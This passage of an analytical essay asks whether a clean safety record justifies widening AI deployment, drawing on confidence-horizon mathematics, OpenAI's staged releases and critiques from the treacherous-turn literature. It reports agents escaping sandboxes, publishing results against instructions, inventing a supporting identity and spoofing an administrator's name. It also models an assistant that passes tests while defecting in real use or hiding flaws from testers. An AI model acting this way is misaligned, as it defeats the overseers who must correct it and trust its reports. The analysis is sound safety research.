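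In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few prior beliefs she can defend. She then updates every complete set of prior beliefs that agrees with them on the record, and reports the most pessimistic result.

This caution greatly increases the number of successes an assessor needs to see. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who wants 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 tasks. If she treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start, she needs to see 4,602 successes in a row. If she specifies only the probabilities that this starting point gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, she needs 46,861. Salako and Muhammad also stress that the method is conservative only relative to the stated beliefs and the statistical model. For instance,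 even a slight tendency for failures to cluster can change the answer considerably.

### The confidence horizon

Bishop and colleagues ask the assessor for only one belief, the probability P that the system has no dangerous fault and so will never cause the harm in question. If the system does have such a fault, they assume that each use has the same chance q of causing harm, independently of other uses, but they assume nothing about how large q is.

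Suppose that n uses have passed without harm. The probability that the next kn uses will also pass without harm is

[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x],

where x = (1 − q)^n is the chance that a faulty system would have produced the clean record. Nobody knows x, so the method uses whichever value makes the result lowest. That value is never at either extreme. A very dangerous system would almost certainly have failed already, and a nearly harmless one would probably survive the next stretch too. The worst case is a system that is dangerous enough to matter and has been lucky so far.

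If P = 0.82 and k = 1, so that the next stretch is as long as the record, the worst value of x is about 0.475. The clean record then raises the probability that the system has no fault from 82% to about 90.6%. That leaves a 9.4% chance of a fault, and a faulty system has a 52.5% chance of causing harm in the next stretch, so the overall risk of harm is about 5%. An assessor who was 82% confident beforehand that the system had no fault can therefore be 95% confident that the next n uses will be clean.

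Bishop and colleagues call this stretch the confidence horizon. The table gives the prior confidence an assessor needs for horizons of different lengths.

| Length of the next stretch, as a multiple k of past clean use | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
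| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The record adds most to an assessor's confidence when the step is small. It can raise her confidence from 50% to 95% for a step one-fifth as long as the record. If the step is a hundred times as long as the record, she can reach 95% only if she was about that confident already, so the record adds almost nothing.

A developer with a prior of 0.82 that the system has no fault accepts a risk of up to 5% each time it doubles its total use. But however many times it does so, the total risk over all future use can never exceed 18%, the prior probability that the system has a fault.

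### A pilot of one million sessions

Suppose an AI developer runs a million sessions with a limited group of users, and a perfect monitor finds no harm. If the developer was 82% confident beforehand that the system had no dangerous fault, it can allow another million sessions and be 95% confident that they will be clean too. With an initial confidence of 92% it could allow five million, and with 50% only 200,000. If it started at 92% but wanted to be 99% confident that the further sessions would be clean, it would have to stop before 400,000.

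If the monitor catches only one harm in ten, all these horizons shrink to about a tenth of their length, so the five million sessions become about 500,000.

A harder problem is that almost nobody could believe a language model has exactly zero chance of causing harm. Bishop and colleagues think this belief is plausible for very simple systems, such as a device that brakes when it detects an obstacle, but generally implausible for complex ones that rely on machine learning. They propose using confidence that the failure rate is below some very low bound instead. If the developer is 92% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, the extra risk over five million sessions is at most about 0.5%, and the calculation hardly changes. If it is 92% confident only that the rate is below one in a million, the calculation fails, because a system at that bound would almost certainly cause harm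 within five million sessions.

The prior has to come from evidence other than the clean record. For a car, it might come from simulated driving, laboratory tests of components and trials on closed tracks. In one of their illustrations, the assessor is 80% confident from this evidence that the accident rate is no more than one in 100 million kilometres. She wants 90% confidence that the test period will pass without an accident, so k is 3. The company can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. It then has 13 car-months of clean driving and a horizon of 39 more car-months, enough to run the nine cars for another 4.3 months.

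Engineers have been badly wrong about such priors. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Both had gone through expensive development and checking.

### When use grows faster than evidence

The horizon is an amount of use, so a growing deployment reaches the end of it sooner. If new cars join a fleet at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time. The horizon ends when total use reaches k + 1 times its present level, which happens when the fleet is √(k + 1) times its present age. The time remaining is therefore √(k + 1) − 1 times the time already elapsed. For k = 5, this multiple is 1.45, whereas constant use would give 5. An AI pilot that built up its million sessions over ten weeks, with use growing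 in the same way, would have a horizon of about 14 weeks instead of 50.

A sudden expansion shortens the horizon more than a gradual one. Bishop and colleagues describe a fleet of five industrial vehicles that runs for two years without an accident. With k = 5, the horizon would be ten years if the fleet stayed at five. If a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

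AI products can expand much faster than this. If the developer in the example opened its system to the public and attracted 100 million sessions a day, it would use up a horizon of five million sessions in 72 minutes. If total use doubles every month, the horizon stays the same length in calendar time, however long the clean record becomes. It is one month for k = 1 and about two and a half months for k = 5.

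Delays in noticing harm make this worse. Suppose use doubles every month and harms take a month to notice. Half of the record is then too recent to count, and a developer working with k = 1 has already used up its horizon by the time it does the calculation.

This objection is serious, but a developer can meet it by limiting growth in use. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "canary" stage in which an updated agent handles only part of the work. Operators can restrict the share of requests it receives, the users it serves, the tools it may call and how long it runs. They could use the confidence horizon to decide how quickly to relax those limits, but it offers no protection if the company lets demand determine how fast use grows.

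### When conditions change

Like the rule of three, the confidence horizon holds only while the system and its use stay the same. Bishop and colleagues warn against predicting winter performance from summer driving. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a claim about an AI model's reliability must specify the users and conditions it covers, because different users ask for different things.

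Agents fit the assumptions particularly badly. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance that a model will complete its next n tasks without failure, which the confidence horizon also concerns. But the definition requires independent tasks, so it excludes agents whose tasks depend on earlier ones through memory or tools. These are the systems for which developers most need reliability estimates.

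An assessor can sometimes keep using an old safety record after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to a self-driving car that has driven through autumn and winter in one city and will drive there in spring and summer. The assessor states that she is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. She bases the second belief on data showing that adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones.

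She wants to know whether the failure rate in summer is below 1 in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, her guaranteed confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. In this example, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit then levels off because she is only 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, which limits how far any amount of winter driving can raise her confidence in the summer failure rate.

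This is a sensible way to give old evidence partial credit, but it depends on the new conditions being no worse. When a bounded deployment expands, they usually are worse. A developer starts with selected users and a few tools, then admits strangers who may try to misuse the system and gives the system more tools that it could misuse. The old evidence therefore comes from easier conditions than the ones it is meant to cover.

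The model also assumes that the car does not change, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. AI developers, however, replace the whole system, often within months.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI applied the stepwise view in 2019 to GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. Because the company feared misuse, it released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the intervals gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. VentureBeat quoted the company's plan to "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones". Each step therefore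 introduced a new model as well as wider use.

In August, after releasing a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, OpenAI wrote that malicious use of it, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change the plan for the last release. In November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the largest version. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no actual cases.

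That was weak evidence. Spammers had no reason to reveal themselves, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. Its detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, which the company did not consider accurate enough for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI might well have found nothing even if misuse had been fairly common.

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University ran a survey that gave the company better evidence than the absence of known misuse, because it compared each step with the next. People rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions of GPT-2 at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the last step made the output only slightly more convincing. Other partners showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, so OpenAI went ahead with the release despite a known risk.

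OpenAI intended the exercise partly as practice. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating them. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had also released a model in stages, praised the intention but questioned the fanfare.

### Iterative deployment

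By 2025, OpenAI had made stepwise release a general doctrine called iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two ways artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a person, might arrive. If AGI came suddenly, developers could practise for it only by treating current systems with more caution than they deserved, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. If AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, developers can make each system safe by learning from the one before. OpenAI now holds the second view and concludes that deployment helps safety.

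The doctrine and the confidence horizon both recommend small steps, but for different reasons. Bishop and colleagues start from a clean record and calculate how far it can be extended. OpenAI mainly expects use to reveal problems while they are still small, so failures are as valuable to it as periods without them. It describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and does not claim that a good record simply carries over.

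The best example is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff saw the model get around restrictions in ways that no test before deployment had revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is good evidence that a small deployment can reveal problems that tests miss, and that the earlier clean tests had established little.

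Critics worry about where the doctrine places the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the 2025 statement tilts the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under the confidence horizon, the developer bears the burden and must justify a high prior before taking even a moderate step.

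OpenAI's formal rules are stricter than Brundage's description suggests. The April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model whose capabilities reach a "High" threshold until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Other developers have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluations during training and before and after deployment, as well as commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

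In 2026, OpenAI extended the steps to earlier stages of a model's development and use. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress, and reports that a new model had to pass an alignment evaluation before broader internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

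Later the same month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each successive threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same name, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. The method of Bishop and colleagues would at least require the developer to state how confident it was beforehand, how confident it needs to be, and how much further use it is asking for.

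### A new model at each step

Iterative deployment assumes that each system is similar enough to the last for lessons from one to apply to the next. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, questions what OpenAI means by "continuous" progress. MIRI says the word usually means that progress follows the trend in past data, and adds that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence depends on assumptions the company has not proved. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, from the newsletter thezvi, disputes the assumption that AI progress will involve no phase changes.

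Even smooth progress can end a clean record abruptly. OpenAI's earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can access. The long-running model often kept trying. Its persistence may have been only an extension of an existing trend, but it caused a harm that the earlier models had not. Their record was clean because they gave up, so it gave no assurance about a more persistent model.

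Bishop and colleagues allow an assessor to count a predecessor's record if the developer can convincingly show that the changes did not reduce safety. Showing this may be possible for a small repair, but it is much harder for a more capable model because the new capabilities are the reason for concern. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes something similar, saying that "emergent complexity at each new level" of capability makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

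The best reply is to start a new record of use with each model. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer systems, recommends first letting an agent investigate live problems while only humans can make changes. Operators would widen the agent's authority only after repeated evidence from this "shadow" stage and from canary trials, and would withdraw it if conditions changed materially. A popular AI service could rebuild a record of a million short sessions within hours, so starting again would cause little delay in checking for harms that appear within one session. It would take far longer to check for harms that appear only after an agent has worked for weeks.

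### When the first failure cannot be undone

A single failure eliminates the confidence horizon in its simplest form. Salako and Muhammad explain that the failure rules out a faultless system, and because the assessor has not said how often a faulty one might fail, the most pessimistic conclusion is that it will fail almost every time. An assessor who states more detailed beliefs at the start can regain confidence through further use without failures. Bishop and colleagues think a total loss of confidence is reasonable early in a car's life, when a safe design should have no accidents.

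That response is adequate when people can stop and recover. For a catastrophe, the developer would need a risk far below 5% before taking the step, and a clean record does little to show that the risk is that low. When the next stretch is as long as the record and the risks are small, the formula guarantees only that the risk is at most about a quarter of the assessor's prior doubt. For it to guarantee a risk of no more than one in a million, she must already have put the chance of a dangerous fault at no more than about 4 in a million. As in Littlewood and Strigini's example, nearly all her confidence has to come from something other than the record.

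Small deployments can also have permanent effects. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* notes that restoring an agent's earlier configuration does not reverse what the agent has already done outside the system. In one of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's model published a result on a public website despite instructions to post only to an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others had already seen it, and at least six later entries in the same public contest cited it. The result was a harmless improvement in training a small language model, but OpenAI would have been equally unable to recall a dangerous one.

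A developer can reduce this risk by making early failures easier to reverse. OpenAI suggests that it might confine a risky model to restricted environments, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model has made while keeping the model itself private. These precautions are sensible, but they make the pilot less like the unrestricted use the developer eventually wants to justify, so a pilot without failures supports a smaller expansion of use.

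## The case that good behaviour so far says little about advanced systems

Extending use in steps makes sense only if good behaviour at one stage is evidence about the next. Some researchers deny that it is for AI systems much more capable than any yet tried. They think a dangerous advanced system would probably have the same clean record as a safe one, either because it had a reason to behave well temporarily or because it had no chance to do serious harm. The record's likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, however long the record, so it would be little evidence of safety.

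### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known version of this argument in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines an AI system that has goals its developers would reject and that understands they can switch it off. While the system is weak, cooperating is its best strategy. Once it is too strong to stop, it stops cooperating and pursues its own goals, a switch Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Behaving well in confinement serves a system with bad goals just as well as one with good goals, so testers cannot tell from good behaviour which kind they have.

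Bostrom also describes how a long safety record could mislead a society. In his scenario, early self-driving cars and military drones cause accidents, and smarter versions cause fewer. After years of this, people conclude from ample data that smarter systems are safer. Developers then build a far more capable system, watch it behave perfectly in confinement, and release it. The trend was real, but it reversed once a system was clever enough to behave well only until its release.

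In another of Bostrom's examples, a developer gives a system the goal of making the project's sponsor happy. At first the system can do this only by being helpful, so it is helpful. Later it becomes able to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. This turn involves no pretence or change of goal, but observing the system's early behaviour would not have shown what it would do with the new ability.

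### Conditions that nobody can test

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argues that developers must align AI (make it pursue what people intend) on the "first critical try". Developers can learn from the mistakes of weak systems, but if a system powerful enough to kill everyone is misaligned, nobody survives to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky expects that people with unlimited retries would solve the problem within a century.

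Developers have to train and test in safe conditions and hope the results carry over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in highly capable systems, and others to return after an early fix. One such problem is that systems may deceive their operators. Yudkowsky guesses that, if deception is about average in how early it appears, around half of the other problems will first appear after it does. Developers could try to provoke these later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked in a far more capable system.

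In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, developed the argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, argues that alignment has to hold once AI could kill everyone if it preferred to, but all testing happens before that point. The supplement compares this to testing whether a co-worker, Bob, would be a good dictator of the country by making him mock dictator of a town. During the trial, the townspeople can still beat Bob up and refuse him the job, and he has no army to send against parliament.

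Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a good theory could support predictions about untested conditions, as it does for engineers who build space probes, but they doubt that a record of past success could. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in many fields, with only small signs of trouble, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Anyone who had relied on it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would still have failed.

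Part of this argument is true by definition. If "after" means the time when a misaligned system would succeed in killing everyone, then nobody can test a misaligned system in that period and survive. How much a system's behaviour changes at the start of that period is still an open question. Newton's laws are still accurate for almost everything engineers build, and they fail in conditions that physicists can now specify. The argument from untestable conditions shows only that the evidence would have to be indirect. It does not establish Yudkowsky's view that safety training on weak systems would break "with near-certainty" in a superintelligence.

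### Christiano's warning

The most prominent recent warning comes from Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and be made safe. In November 2026, *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that Christiano had told an audience in Toronto there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that if development continues as fast as possible, the chance is "something like a coin flip".

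Two months earlier, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) had put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, taking everything into account. The coin-flip estimate assumes that nobody slows down, so the two three-year figures are not directly comparable. Christiano also warned that the September numbers were subjective and did not come from a model that yields stable estimates.

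Christiano argues that because developers train AI agents by rewarding them for scoring well, an agent can learn to pursue the score, or something correlated with it, instead of what its developers wanted. Such an agent behaves well wherever good behaviour earns the score. Christiano also said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

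Unlike Bostrom's story, which begins with a record of good behaviour, Christiano's warning rests partly on observed failures. Wells quotes Christiano as saying that recent months have brought roughly what we might expect to see shortly before something really bad.

### Concealment and opportunity

These arguments combine two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that a system may behave well because it expects somebody to be watching. The second is that a more capable system, or the same system in a more powerful position, has options that the tested one never had.

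A bank clerk who has never stolen anything may be honest, may have noticed the camera above the till, or may never have had the key to the vault. A hidden camera could distinguish the first two explanations but could not rule out the third. The mock dictatorship is a vivid example, but it is confusing because it combines the last two explanations. Bob is being watched and also lacks an army.

In principle, a tester can overcome concealment by making tests look exactly like real use or by monitoring the system without its knowledge. A later section covers measurements of whether current models recognise tests and change their behaviour. A lack of opportunity is harder to fix, because a realistic test would have to include the dangerous option. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Testers cannot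 put a system in a large number of these situations to see how it behaves.

Testers can instead trick a weaker system into believing it has such an option. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only systems that are easy enough to fool, and that being told about a weapon differs from having built one and understood it in detail. Their objection is a good reason to give little weight to a pass. A failure would still be useful, because a system that seizes a fake opportunity has shown that something is wrong.

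A system may behave well in a limited deployment because it is concealing its goals or because it has had no opportunity to do serious harm. Concealment is the more demanding explanation, since the system must have goals it would benefit from hiding, know that testing happens, and act on that knowledge. Lack of opportunity assumes almost nothing about the system, and the same concern applies to any person promoted to a position of power. It is therefore no reason by itself to expect the system to behave badly when given more power, but it does mean that the system's record doesn't show how it would behave then.

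### A model of testing a coding assistant

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) uses game theory to work out what testing achieves when an AI can conceal misalignment. In its example, a company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. In each test or use, the assistant either complies by writing secure code or defects by writing code with a security flaw. An aligned assistant always complies, while a misaligned one prefers to defect in real use. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned.

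The naive safety case assumes that a misaligned assistant defects at a fixed rate, independently on each task. If that rate is 1%, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. An aligned assistant is certain to pass, so if the odds of misalignment were even before testing, a clean record reduces them to below 1 to 20,000. If the company released a misaligned assistant that had passed by luck, the assistant would defect about 100 times in 10,000 uses.

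Now suppose that a misaligned assistant acts strategically and always knows whether it is being tested. It complies in every test and defects in every real use. Aligned and misaligned assistants are then both certain to pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of misalignment stays at 50%, however many tests are run. This result holds only if the assistant is strategic, can tell tests from use, and is concerned only with what happens in use. Kovařík and colleagues point out that even then, tests would set a lower bound on what the assistant can do.

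#### When the assistant cannot tell

The company could instead make its tests indistinguishable from real use. The assistant must then choose a single probability p of defecting, which applies everywhere. A high p would expose it in testing and a low p would gain it little afterwards. In the simplest version, the assistant gains one unit for each flaw it introduces and nothing for complying or for being rejected. It therefore maximises its chance of passing multiplied by the expected number of flaws,

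(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p.

The maximum is at p = 1/1,001. A misaligned assistant then has about a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it introduces about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. A clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27%, which is far less reassuring than the naive calculation.

Running more tests would not improve that 27%, but it would make a misaligned assistant introduce flaws less often. With 10,000 tests, the best p falls to about 1 in 10,000, and the chance of passing is still 37%. The assistant would then introduce about one flaw in 10,000 uses instead of ten.

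The difference is greater if the assistant also gains a little from complying in use. If complying is worth more than about a thousandth as much to it as defecting, its best choice over 1,000 tests is never to defect. The clean record then provides no evidence that the assistant is aligned, yet the assistant causes no harm as long as it cannot tell tests from use. A developer could defend a claim about the assistant's behaviour under those conditions but not one about its goals.

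#### When there are occasional clues

Perfectly realistic tests are hard to make, so Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that usually cannot tell a test from real use but sometimes sees an unmistakable sign. It complies if the sign could appear only in a test and defects if the sign could appear only in real use. Without a sign, its behaviour depends on which kind of sign is more common. If signs are common in tests but rare in real use, their absence suggests real use, so the assistant may defect during a test and get caught. If signs of real use are common, the assistant can comply until it sees one.

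An assistant may do best to defect only when it is certain it is not being tested, even if it is rarely certain. Suppose it can never identify a test as a test, but can recognise 1 in 100 real uses as real. If it defects only in those cases, it passes every test and then introduces about 100 flaws in 10,000 real uses. With 1,000 tests and no gain from complying, waiting for certainty is its best strategy if it can recognise more than about 1 in 1,000 real uses. With 10,000 tests, the threshold drops to about 1 in 10,000, because the extra tests make it riskier to defect when unsure.

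| A misaligned assistant that … | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Probability of misalignment after a pass, starting from 50% | Flaws in 10,000 uses, if misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| defects at a fixed rate of 1% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.004% | 100 |
| always recognises real use | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| never recognises real use, and chooses its best rate | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| recognises 1 real use in 100, and never a test | 100% | 50% | 100 |

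These figures assume that the company never withdraws the assistant. If the company monitored real use and withdrew the assistant after finding the first flaw, it would avoid most of the 100 flaws in the last row. That would help much less if the first flaw caused a catastrophe.

#### When testers miss the harm

The calculations so far also assume that testers recognise every flaw. The model's last version adds an option called "pretend", in which the assistant takes whichever undetectable action best serves its goals. It might write flawed code that looks like it works. Testers cannot distinguish pretending from complying, so a misaligned assistant never has a reason to comply. By the same arithmetic, if an undetectable flaw is worth more to it than a thousandth of an obvious one, it will pretend every time and pass every test. In practice, aligned assistants also make mistakes, so testers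 may excuse a deliberate flaw as an honest error.

Kovařík and colleagues present these as toy models and warn against taking them too literally. In the version with indistinguishable tests, enough testing can make the harm as small as the company likes, but this is false if the system sometimes recognises real use or can cause harm that nobody detects. The 50% starting point is also an assumption.

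### Clumsy deception and gradual progress

The computer scientist Andrew Ng gives the most optimistic reply in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter to readers. During a game of hide-and-seek, Ng clearly heard his five-year-old daughter tell her little brother, in a stage whisper, to say she was in the bathroom while she hid in the closet. Ng thinks deception in AI would also develop gradually, so people would "see it coming from far away" and have plenty of time to stop it, provided they kept testing and monitoring.

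If this is right, a system that could deceive its testers perfectly would have had predecessors that tried and failed. A record with no failed attempts would therefore suggest that no such system exists yet. This is a sound answer to the strongest form of the treacherous turn, in which a system shows no warning signs before it switches to bad behaviour.

The events of 2026 partly support Ng. According to Field, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When the code's maintainer got in its way, the agent tried to hide what it had done and created a second identity to vouch for it. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and imitated an administrator's username by replacing one letter with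 a near-identical Cyrillic one. Both attempts at deception were discovered, and neither was highly skilled.

But these attempts also make a later absence of deception less reassuring. Before anyone had seen clumsy deception, its absence suggested that systems could not deceive well. Now that people have seen it, its disappearance could mean that developers have eliminated the behaviour or that systems have become better at deceiving. Kovařík and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that researchers penalised for showing deceptive reasoning. It eventually learned to hide the signs of that reasoning but continued to misbehave.

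A system can also hide behaviour without an ability that develops in stages. The same paper describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. To eliminate fast replicators, the researchers checked replication rates in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time. This required no planning by the organisms, because selection against fast replication in the tests favoured any that passed them.

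Ng also argues that sudden jumps in ability can be an artefact of measurement. If a model must get ten digits right, and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily, its score for complete answers will seem to jump. A later section examines the evidence for this. For a safety record, however, the all-or-nothing measure may be the one that matters. If a harmful plan has ten independent steps and the chance of completing each rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing the plan rises from about 0.1% to 35%. A developer who counted only completed plans would have a clean record until shortly before it had a serious problem. Measuring the separate steps would have revealed the change earlier, so Ng's point is a good argument for doing so.

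Gradual progress also does not guarantee much time, because many small steps could come faster than people can check them. Christiano thinks that once AI fully automates AI research, algorithms could improve more in six months than they have since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed nearly a decade ago. In the wiki case, according to Moody, OpenAI apparently knew what had happened many months before the public did.

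Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to waste the warnings they get. *Will there be warning shots?*, another supplement to their book, argues that early signs of danger will be ambiguous, appearing a small fraction of the time and in contrived settings, and that people will get used to them. It contrasts AI companies with NASA, which traced the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 to its probable causes. According to the supplement, AI developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare and never find out what went wrong inside it.

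Describing the public response as "a collective shrug" now looks too pessimistic. Ajeya Cotra of METR helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The interview *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026) includes the warning that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". OpenAI also made fixes after the incidents with its long-running model, though these may have reduced the behaviour without explaining it.

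### How good the evidence for scheming is

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute dispute a different part of the sceptical case. They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers who had raised chimpanzees almost as their own children reported that the animals could sign remarkably well. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimp called Nim and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

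Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research relies too heavily on anecdotes. In one famous example, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser. Many studies also lack a proper comparison. In one study of deliberate underperformance, the researchers had instructed or trained the models to underperform, so the results may show only that models follow instructions.

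The paper also argues that no agreed theory specifies what would count as scheming, and that a sinister cover story can make ordinary confusion look like a plot. A model ordered both to finish its task and to shut down may waver between the two, much as it might if told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better, though nobody would call the dessert case a threat to humanity. The paper also objects to words such as "pretending" for systems that can play any role a prompt gives them.

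These criticisms are fair, and they show that the experiments available in mid-2025 gave little evidence of how often models would scheme in ordinary use. This weakens one reason for starting with a high probability of misalignment. It does not make a clean record more informative, because a scenario too artificial to show that a model would misbehave in real use cannot show that it would behave well either. Summerfield and colleagues say that they are not calling scheming impossible, or even unlikely, in future models.

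Some of the evidence from 2026 is harder to dismiss as role-play. The Claude agent that invented a supporter for itself was dealing with a real website and maintainer during testing by the same institute. Moody also dislikes human terms and calls talk of "rogue" agents unhelpful, but still counts three major incidents in which agents got out of their sandboxes and took unauthorised actions. That count does not show how often such incidents happen, and in the GitHub case the agent was also trying to complete its assigned task. Concealing misconduct to finish a task is worrying, but it falls well short of behaving perfectly for months while waiting for a chance to seize power.

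### Whether any record could count

Critics also ask what the sceptics would accept as evidence against their view. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that the book's title would lead readers to expect a great deal of evidence. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned. Leaving these out would make sense if there were a single threshold beyond which everything is lost, but the review says that experience with AI so far does not suggest one.

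The idea of a single threshold was easier to defend when people expected AI to gain power all at once. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, quotes an early scenario of Yudkowsky's in which the first AI to improve itself beyond human level would potentially have "nearly absolute physical power over our world". If AI systems instead gain power gradually, they will have many chances to do moderate harm before they can do irreversible harm. How they handle those chances is evidence, though it is weaker if a system can see that waiting would bring a better chance.

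By Sober's reasoning about fossils, sceptics also have to accept that if misconduct in a test makes misalignment more probable, the absence of misconduct makes it at least slightly less probable. Anyone who cites the incidents of 2026 as a warning, as Christiano does, must grant that a year without them would have been somewhat reassuring. How reassuring depends on how likely a dangerous system would have been to misbehave in that time, and nobody can measure that for a system as capable as the ones Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe.

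## The case that a clean record counts only with an account of why the system is safe

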